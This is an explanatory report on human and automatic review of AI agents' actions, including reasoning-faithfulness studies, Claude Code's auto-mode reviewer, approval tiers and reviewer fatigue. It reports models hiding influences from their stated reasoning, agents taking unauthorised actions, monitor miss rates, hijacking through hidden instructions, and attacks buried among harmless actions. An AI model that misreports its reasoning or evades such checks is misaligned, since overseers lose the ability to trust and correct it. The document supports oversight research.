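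Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw something similar in an exploratory study in which 12 people judged an agent's finished answers using different summaries of its work. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". People recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so part of the gap may be due to task difficulty.

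The researchers then improved the list and tested it on 12 new people against the agent's ordinary record of its steps. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the list, compared with 271 seconds with the record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the list and 73% with the record, too small a difference to mean much with so few people. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the list, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The list showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even if the report was false, and the researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the higher confidence. The participants were judging completed work, so the results may not carry over exactly to actions awaiting approval.

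Links to evidence can reassure people in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A clerk may likewise think a request with six links is well supported without opening any of them.

### When explanations help

Explanations reduce mistaken agreement with an AI when they make checking its answer much easier than redoing the work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to pick a maze's true exit from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, that route passed through a wall.

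In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. It reduced those mistakes in the largest mazes, where the puzzle was hard to solve alone. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same route but did not help, because they were too laborious to follow. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions, although only 15 people saw that version. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one.

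Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. This fits the ledger study, in which people who saw organised evidence decided about five seconds faster than those who had to search a log. It also explains why the good Lindqvist request puts the old and new account numbers side by side. The clerk could look up both numbers, but few people would do so for every payment.

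Every wrong route in the mazes visibly crossed a wall, but an error in a payment request is visible only if somebody has designed the screen to show the relevant fact. Even then, if a fraudster had also altered the company's record of Lindqvist's previous account, the two numbers would match, and the clerk would probably approve the payment sooner and more confidently than before.

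## Can the reviewer trust the agent's stated reasoning?

The clerk who reads "Invoice matches order, payment due Friday" could doubt it for three separate reasons. The statement may be false, it may not match the payment the agent is about to make, or it may leave out what led the model to propose that payment. Researchers call an account faithful if it reports the real influences on a model's answer.

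A justification can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the agent misreads a due date and proposes to pay a month early, "payment due Friday" is false but faithful, because the agent did rely on that date. If the agent writes that it will use Lindqvist's usual account but the tool call contains the new number, the justification does not match the action. The justification on the clerk's screen is true and matches the tool call, but it omits the email that led to the new account number.

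The clerk can check the facts against the company's records and compare the text with the tool call. Faithfulness is much harder to check, because somebody has to run the model again without the email to see what the agent would have done.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking it the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint. Suppose the model answers B to a chemistry question, then switches to D when told that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. The researchers conclude that the hint changed the answer, and they check whether the reasoning trace, or "chain of thought", mentions the professor. If the trace argues for D purely from chemistry, it is unfaithful, even if the argument is convincing.

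In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models of the time this way, using six types of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which applies the same method to more models, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a detailed account is not necessarily complete.

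Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not clearly better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same cases a second way raised the overall rate to 82.6%. The percentages depend heavily on the test, and none of them shows how often a payments agent would disclose a suspicious email.

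The differences between hints may be more useful to an organisation. When the hint was an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, the model acknowledged it in its reasoning in 79.4% of cases. It did so in 53.9% of cases for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that it had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Ordinary office influences look more like the last two hints. If an agent can see that the clerk approved similar payments last month, or that the finance director wants an invoice settled, it may propose a payment partly for that reason without mentioning it.

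Young also compared the reasoning traces with the answers written for the user. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. The keyword search is crude, and the models only had to choose an option, so some answers may have been too short to mention anything else. Still, an agent's justification, like those answers, is written for a reader, and a reviewer who sees only the justification may miss an influence that is plain in the trace.

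The reviewer often cannot read the agent's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer their customers, found in May 2026 that OpenAI's reasoning models gave developers summaries rather than the raw text, and that some of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. A company that adds a "show reasoning" button to its approval screen may therefore be showing the reviewer a model-written summary.

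### When the model needs its written reasoning

One objection to hint tests is that the questions are too easy. A model that can answer without writing anything down may produce its reasoning afterwards, as a rationalisation. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the reasoning becomes a reliable guide once a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing it out.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested this claim with hard classification tasks in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). In one task, a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to diagnose thyroid conditions from patients' records. The researchers kept only the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. They then removed one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model was right with and without that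 fact.

If the model is right at rate p₁ with the fact and p₀ without it, then at least (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ of its correct answers with the fact depended on it, assuming the remaining evidence is equally useful in both versions. Suppose a model is right in 50 of 100 runs when it is given the patient's sex and in 40 of 100 when it isn't. At least 10 of the 50 correct answers then depended on the patient's sex, so faithful reasoning should cite it in at least 20% of those 50 runs.

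Where these facts made a noticeable difference, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never listed either as a factor. When the researchers inserted the patient's sex after the model had settled on an answer, it had only about 7% of its usual effect. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the written reasoning, which did not mention it.

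Bürger and colleagues show that necessary reasoning can be unfaithful, but they studied harmless tasks and models far smaller than the leading ones, so their result doesn't establish how often this happens in a commercial agent. Their calculation applies to a large set of runs and cannot establish whether a fact influenced any particular one, so even with a well-tested agent, the clerk has no guarantee about the stated reasoning for the request on the screen. A model could also score perfectly by citing every fact as influential, but if a justification listed every field on the invoice, the clerk would still not know which field mattered.

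### Why reasoning may become less informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a paper by researchers at several competing AI companies and elsewhere, described readable reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. More recent work gives reasons to think the opportunity is indeed fragile.

Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how OpenAI's methods of building models affect how much a model can work out without writing its reasoning down, and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better in their initial training, and models with certain changes of architecture, can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards, can increase its control over its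 written reasoning, and so can training on text produced by other models. The researchers call both properties imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening, so visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight.

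OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model respected the limits of its tasks better than its predecessor did, but that its reasoning was less revealing. A company that upgraded its payments agent to a model like this might get fewer bad approval requests, but also less informative explanations of those that remained.

The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages models to keep as much information as possible about their output in their reasoning. On three benchmarks, the method made it easier for other software to predict a model's safety-related behaviour from its reasoning. But a customer who buys access to a finished model can't apply such training and has to work with whatever reasoning the supplier provides.

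### Hiding the agent's account from the reviewer

If an agent's justification can be persuasive without being faithful to its reasoning, a designer might withhold it from the reviewer. Anthropic did this for an automatic reviewer in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this reviewer as a second model that decides whether potentially harmful actions may run without the user's approval. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results its tools returned.

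Anthropic's main worry about the agent's prose is that the reviewer could accept a rationalisation, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. The company wants the reviewer to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". It removes tool results because web pages and files may contain hostile instructions.

When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer became worse at recognising actions that went beyond what users had authorised. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things users had plainly asked for. These tests support the design but don't prove that persuasion was the problem. Anthropic describes adding the messages and results together, which doesn't show which of them had the effect, and it suggests that a shorter transcript is also easier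 to read. The tests included only 52 real unauthorised actions.

A drawback of hiding the agent's explanation is that the automatic reviewer can't determine where a value came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. For the Lindqvist payment, the reviewer would have the bank account number ending 4471 but not the email that led to the change.

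Hiding the agent's reasoning from the reviewer also removes evidence of intent. Suppose an agent proposes two payments of €4,200 on the same invoice. The supplier may have agreed to instalments, or the agent may be keeping each payment under a €5,000 approval threshold. The tool calls would be identical in either case, but the reasoning might show which explanation is right. Anthropic accepts that reading the reasoning can catch problems its reviewer would miss, and treats the two methods as complementary.

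Even without the agent's prose, the reviewer can misjudge what the user meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which did not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. A reviewer could make a similar mistake with the instruction "Pay approved invoices when due" if nobody has added a rule about new bank details.

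### Does the argument apply to people?

Experiments by Bansal and colleagues showed that people are also open to persuasion. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. They also cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A clerk who first reads the agent's statement "Invoice matches order" may look for the matching order and check nothing else.

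But Anthropic compared inputs to a model reviewer, so its results do not show that people decide better without an agent's explanation. The model can read every command in a session. A clerk with a few minutes and only a bare tool call would know less than with the explanation, and might approve the call out of habit. A company can remove the agent's explanation and still give the clerk the facts by using a monitor outside the agent, like the one behind Hossain and colleagues' ledger.

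For human reviewers, when the agent's justification appears may matter more than whether it appears. The approval screen could show the facts from the company's records first and reveal the justification only after the clerk has chosen a provisional answer. This would reduce anchoring and still let the clerk learn from the agent's account. The extra step would suit only payments that already get a detailed request.

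### What the reasoning still exposes

An agent's stated reasoning can be useful even when it is imperfect. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) found that monitors given a model's reasoning outperformed those given only its actions, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. OpenAI writes in its account of the same research, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, that monitoring the reasoning could be "far more effective" than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

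These results are compatible with the failures in hint tests, because a warning in the reasoning is much more informative than the absence of one. The clerk has good reason to hold the payment if the trace records that the new account number came from an unfamiliar address and that nobody has phoned Lindqvist, but learns little from a trace that mentions no problem. Suppose ten fraudulent emails each redirect a payment, and the traces mention seven of the emails. Reading the traces could stop seven payments, but a clerk who took the absence of a warning as reassurance might approve the other three more quickly than before.

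### Checking a justification against records

The reviewer should therefore treat a justification as a set of claims, each of which needs support from somewhere else. Suppose the agent writes a fuller and more persuasive justification for the Lindqvist payment:

> Invoice 20618 matches an approved order and is due on Friday. Lindqvist has moved to a new bank, so I am using its updated account. Paying now will avoid a late fee.

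| Claim | Where to check | What the clerk finds |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice matches an approved order | Invoice and order | True, but irrelevant to who owns the account |
| Payment is due on Friday | Invoice | True |
| Lindqvist has moved to a new bank | Phone call to the number in the 2024 contract | Nobody has called; the only source is the email |
| The agent is using the updated account | Tool call and supplier record | True; both end in 4471 |
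| Paying now will avoid a late fee | Contract | False; fees start 14 days after the due date |

Three of the five claims are true, but the clerk should not decide by counting them. The organisation could lose €8,400 if the claim about the new bank is false, and that claim has no reliable support. The false claim about the fee also matters, because it made waiting look expensive. The clerk can refuse the payment without knowing whether the fee, the email or something else led the model to propose it.

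The records have to be independent of the agent. If the agent can write to the supplier's file, it may have written the note there that reads "new account confirmed by phone". To verify the call, the clerk would need the name of the employee who made it, or an entry in the phone system.

Faithfulness becomes more important when the company considers letting the agent make similar payments without asking. Suppose the email had been genuine. The payment would have been correct, and every claim about the bank would have passed the clerk's check, even if the agent would have accepted a new account number from any email. To test whether it would, the company could adapt the hint test by running the agent on copies of its records, with and without a forged email. If the agent pays the new account in 60 of 100 runs with the email and in none without it, the email caused the change in all 60. If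 only 20 of those 60 justifications mention the email, the clerk would usually not see the reason for the change, and the company should not let the agent pay new accounts unchecked.

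## Which actions should wait for a person?

A payment to an account the company has never used should wait for a clerk to approve it. Most other payments probably should not, because every extra request takes the clerk's attention away from the requests that matter. The company therefore has to decide in advance which payments to hold.

### Four tiers of risk

Guidance for developers usually sorts actions into tiers by how much damage they could do and how hard they would be to undo. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, written for customers who build agents on Amazon's cloud, has three: the agent acts alone, acts and notifies someone, or waits for approval. A fourth tier covers actions that the agent may never take. The payments company might use the tiers like this:

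| Tier | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Carries out the call and logs it | Schedule €60 for the regular stationer, whose invoice matches the order |
| Run and notify | Carries out the call and tells the clerk | Schedule €900 for a known supplier whose invoice is 3% above the order; the clerk has two days to cancel |
| Ask | Holds the call until someone decides | Pay Lindqvist €8,400 at its new account |
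| Never | Refuses the call and offers no approve button | Raise the agent's own spending limit |

The "run and notify" tier works only if the clerk can still undo the action after reading the message. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, distinguishes between whether software can restore the data and whether anyone can reverse the consequences.

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) rate twelve classes of action mainly by reversibility. They class blocking a card as partially reversible and releasing a bank transfer as irreversible. Judging by the action alone, they consider an agent that reads records without supervision less risky than one that drafts a transfer for one-click approval.

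A tier should apply to a particular call, not to a whole tool. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts office agents' calls into four risk levels and gives the example of a tool whose narrow searches and bulk exports belong in different tiers. The tier can also depend on quantity. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) rates creating one support ticket as low-risk and creating 50 in a batch as medium-risk. An agent that pays fifty €400 invoices in an afternoon moves €20,000 without reaching a €500 per-payment threshold, so the company also needs a cap on the daily total.

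The order in which software applies the tiers can change the result. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe a gate that checks the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and sends any remaining actions to a person. This order prevents an overly broad permission from overriding a prohibition. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

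An organisation can prohibit an agent from taking an action while still letting its user take it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which are actions the automatic reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside server. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic argues that its automatic reviewer is safer than a typical user clicking through prompts, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The Singaporean regulator IMDA also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, with regular audits of whether the oversight works.

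An audit may show that reviewers approve requests in the "ask" tier without properly considering them. Hsu and colleagues would look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request. If the log shows that reviewers consistently approve by reflex, they would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

### When asking is worth the cost

A simple calculation can help decide which tier a payment belongs in. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and B the benefit if a harmless one does. A review costs c, which includes the reviewer's time and any delay. The reviewer refuses a share d of harmful requests (the catch rate) and a share f of harmless ones (the false-rejection rate).

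If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is:

(1 − p)·B − p·L

If it asks, the company pays for the review, loses the benefit of some harmless actions and avoids some of the losses:

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − d)·L − c

Asking is better when the second value is larger than the first, which simplifies to:

**p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B**

The left side is the loss the reviewer can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the benefit lost when the reviewer mistakenly refuses an action.

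Suppose a bad payment would cost €50,000 and a review costs €5. Ignoring mistaken refusals, asking for approval is worthwhile when p is greater than c/(d·L), where p is the probability that the payment is harmful, c is the cost of a review, d is the share of harmful payments the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from a harmful payment. If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful payments, the threshold is about 0.011%, or one payment in 9,000. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did in an experiment with dangerous commands, the threshold is about 0.074%, or one in 1,360. Both figures are illustrative, and the second assumes that a clerk would do as badly with payments as the testers did with commands.

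Mistaken refusals raise both thresholds. If the reviewer refuses one in ten harmless payments, and each mistaken refusal costs €50 in lost discounts and staff time, the thresholds roughly double, to 0.022% and 0.147%.

The case for asking a person to approve an average payment of €2,000 is weak. At the Irish fraud rate of about 1 in 10,000, even the better reviewer would prevent an expected loss of only 18 cents, and the review costs €5. The case is stronger for Lindqvist's €8,400 payment. If one in fifty changes of bank details were fraudulent (a figure invented for this example), even the worse reviewer would prevent an expected loss of about €23.

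A poor catch rate makes asking less worthwhile, but that doesn't mean the agent should go ahead alone, because the formula compares only asking and acting and leaves out blocking the payment. With a one-in-fifty chance of fraud, paying Lindqvist has an expected loss of €168, which is probably much more than the company gains by paying this week. If the clerk is likely to approve the payment without checking, the company should block it until somebody has phoned the supplier.

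In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which evaluates when language models hand decisions to people, the agent escalates when its confidence falls below 1 − c/L. This is the same rule if the reviewer makes no mistakes. In the €50,000 example, the agent would have to be 99.99% confident to act alone. The paper also proves that any consistent bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected cost.

Few companies could measure p precisely enough to apply such a threshold. A company with 50,000 payments a year and perhaps five frauds cannot reliably tell a risk of 1 in 9,000 from 1 in 5,000. Software can learn a threshold from past approvals, but it also learns the reviewers' mistakes. The formula is more useful for ranking kinds of payment, such as those to new accounts, than for setting an exact threshold.

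People may also disagree about which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used a language model to simulate three reviewers with different attitudes labelling 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

The formula also leaves out the organisation's risk appetite. It treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €50,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of €50, although the first could use up the board's annual limit at once. A cautious board might give large losses extra weight, which would lower the threshold for asking a person. An engineer who sets the threshold alone decides on the board's behalf how much weight large losses get.

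### Why asking more can catch less

So far the catch rate has been fixed, but it may fall as the number of requests grows. Suppose one of the day's 200 requests is harmful. If the clerk reviews all 200 with a catch rate of 5%, they catch 0.05 harmful requests a day on average. Now suppose software sends the clerk only the 20 requests it rates riskiest, these include the harmful one three times in four, and the clerk's catch rate is 17%. The average rises to 0.75 × 0.17, or about 0.13.

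This example is also hypothetical. Anthropic's testers caught roughly 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Using those rates here assumes that a clerk would tire in the same way and that a shorter queue would prevent it. Applying 5% to the whole day also understates what the clerk would catch, because the clerk would start fresh. With a catch rate of 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% for the rest, reviewing everything would catch 0.08.

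The comparison depends most on how well the software sorts requests. Against the harsher figure of 0.05, the short list does better if it includes the harmful request more than about 29% of the time. Twenty requests picked at random would include it only 10% of the time and do worse than reviewing everything. Even with good sorting, about 87% of the harmful requests still go through, so the company would also need other safeguards.

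Turan simulated the same trade-off with the 125 coding actions, many of them chosen to be difficult. The simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software requested approval for every action, 57% of the dangerous ones went through. The best policy requested approval for about 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. These results depend on Turan's assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers.

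An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success when the software sent the reviewer about 88% of routine actions. When it sent about 26%, the attack always failed with 50 harmless actions but began to succeed with more than about 100.

One person may also have to answer several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that the best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting, so scoring each agent's question separately cannot always give the best order. Their model covers requests for missing information and assumes the person always answers correctly. But approval requests also compete for the person's attention, so the cost c should include the delay to everything else in the queue.

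### Approving a plan or each step

An organisation can also reduce the number of requests by having people approve a plan instead of every step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely, which may be true, but there are other explanations.

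A plan contains many steps, and a user who dislikes any of them may reject the whole plan. If each step independently had a 3% chance of drawing an objection, users would object to at least one step in about 39% of sixteen-step plans. The gap could therefore appear even if people read plans and permission requests with equal care.

Developers often reject a plan just to get it revised. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes plan review as a loop in which the developer sends a plan back with comments and the agent revises it. A developer who accepts the third version has rejected two plans out of three without stopping the work. A refused command more often means the user doesn't want it to run at all.

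People also ask for plans when they are more likely to disagree with the agent. Practitioners told Felder and colleagues that they often sent small changes straight to the agent and reserved planning for large features or unfamiliar systems. By contrast, most permission prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even careful users would reject few of them, which would partly explain a low rejection rate.

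Other evidence suggests that people also often skim plans. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Felder and colleagues also cite a coding tool whose users approved 82% of plans. None of these rates measures how often people catch harmful plans, because nobody has counted the harmful plans among those accepted and rejected.

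Plans let people correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, but the agent may not follow a plan after it is accepted. One practitioner had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of its work. Payments are easier to check against a plan than software is. The clerk could approve a list of Friday's payments, with each payee, account and amount, and the gate could hold any call that did not match a line on the list.

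### When to check during a long task

Software can request approval at selected points, a middle option between having a person approve only the plan and having them approve every step. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that chooses those points to save the user time. Each check takes a few seconds, but if nobody notices a mistake until the end, the user has to search the whole task for it and repeat everything after it. The model uses the agent's chance of error at each step to weigh the time spent on checks against the time lost to mistakes found late.

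Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task once with checks at points the model chose and once with a check only at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and 2% when it made it midway, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

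Zhou and colleagues measured time, using tasks in which repeating some steps could correct any mistake. A payment agent's most dangerous step is usually the last, sending the money, and repeating that step does not bring the money back. A model that only minimises time could therefore put too little weight on the check before payment, which matters most. The researchers suggest exploring mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

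Participants' views of which tasks needed checking did not always match how often agents made errors. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it. This is a reason to be careful about letting users choose the tiers.

### Why rules written in advance blocked less

Yan tested what happens when users do choose. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands in August 2026. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's request and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

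Each participant used one of three permission designs. In the first, they approved or denied every action. In the second, a model allowed eight requested actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant to decide. In the third, participants began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

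| Permission design | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| Automatic review first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 s |

After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions that people blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower when they wrote rules than when they were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than with automatic review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most requested actions went ahead under all three designs. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over an 18-action day.

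The rules blocked so little mainly because most of them left the decision to participants when an action came up. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 of the group's 245 unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 133 of them. The "allow" rules let through only 15, so participants had explicitly approved about nine in ten of the unrequested actions that went ahead.

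It is less clear why these participants approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were prompted about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action and 46% in the group with automatic review. Part of the difference could be selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompts in that category, which left more permissive people to answer them. But selection cannot explain the whole gap, since 60% of the unrequested actions still went ahead when everyone in the rules group and every automatic decision is counted. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan's data cannot show whether it did, and participants reported similar levels of control under all three designs.

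The categories were also broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. For private information, "never" would have blocked only unrequested actions, but 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask", not knowing what the assistant would try to do later.

The experiment has other limits. No real money or data was at stake. Approving an action that nobody requested is also not always a mistake, since some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Finally, Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them.

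Yan suggests using narrower rules, such as allowing messages to familiar recipients but requiring approval for new ones. Yan also suggests showing users how many prompts an "ask" rule is likely to produce. A company could also give the two jobs that Yan's participants combined to different people. The software could enforce the finance director's instruction to phone suppliers before using new bank details, and the clerk with an urgent invoice on Friday morning could not override it.

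## How often do reviewers catch a dangerous action, and what helps?

Holding payments for the clerk's approval protects the company only if the clerk refuses bad payments. The most direct evidence on how often reviewers refuse dangerous actions comes from programming, and the company that gathered it offers an automatic alternative to human review.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, the default on most individual and team plans of Claude Code. To compare auto mode with human review, the company had hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the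 vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they refused only six that auto mode let through. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

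With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points, but there are bigger reasons to doubt it. A tester in a throwaway environment has less reason to read a prompt than an engineer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3% of them, as Claude Code's users do, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, so at least some of them were reading.

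Fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to make the swap. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, the late group would have contained more careless people from the start.

Engineers working on their own systems may well do better than 13.6%. But a board that assumes reviewers are careful could greatly underestimate its exposure. If the payments company's board believes the clerk catches 90% of fraudulent payments and the true figure is 14%, then 86% get through instead of 10%, and the company loses more than eight times as much to these frauds as the board expected.

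### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade each on two scales from 0 to 10. The first scale measured the severity of any harm, with 0 for a reversible action on the user's own workspace, 7 for something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

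Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level the company tested.

These users had real work at stake, so the main objection to the experiment does not apply to them. However, they were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people may keep manual approval because their work is risky. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and the pipeline may flag the two kinds at different rates. For example, it might flag 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic publishes neither the flagging rates nor the number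 of sessions.

The experiment and the production data have different weaknesses, so together they are reasonable evidence that people who click through routine prompts stop few dangerous commands. They are weaker evidence of how much safer auto mode is.

### How the automatic check works and what it misses

Many of the agent's actions do not go through the automatic check. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the agent can read and search without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because developers can review those edits through version control. The check covers shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, but it does not see the agent's reasoning.

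The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the calls it flags go to the second stage, which reasons about them before deciding. If the second stage blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user.

| | Harmless calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls | Unauthorised actions missed, from 52 real cases | Data theft missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts |
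|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms about 20-fold, but more than doubles the share of unauthorised actions that get through. By choosing this trade-off, the supplier has decided how much risk is acceptable for every customer who uses the check.

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, which may make the result look better than it should. It collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so unauthorised actions that nobody noticed are missing. Some of the misses came from treating the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent.

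Outside firms have since tested the check for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of the hijacking results. He doubts that any version could stop a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch "model files" with a second program that steals the user's data.

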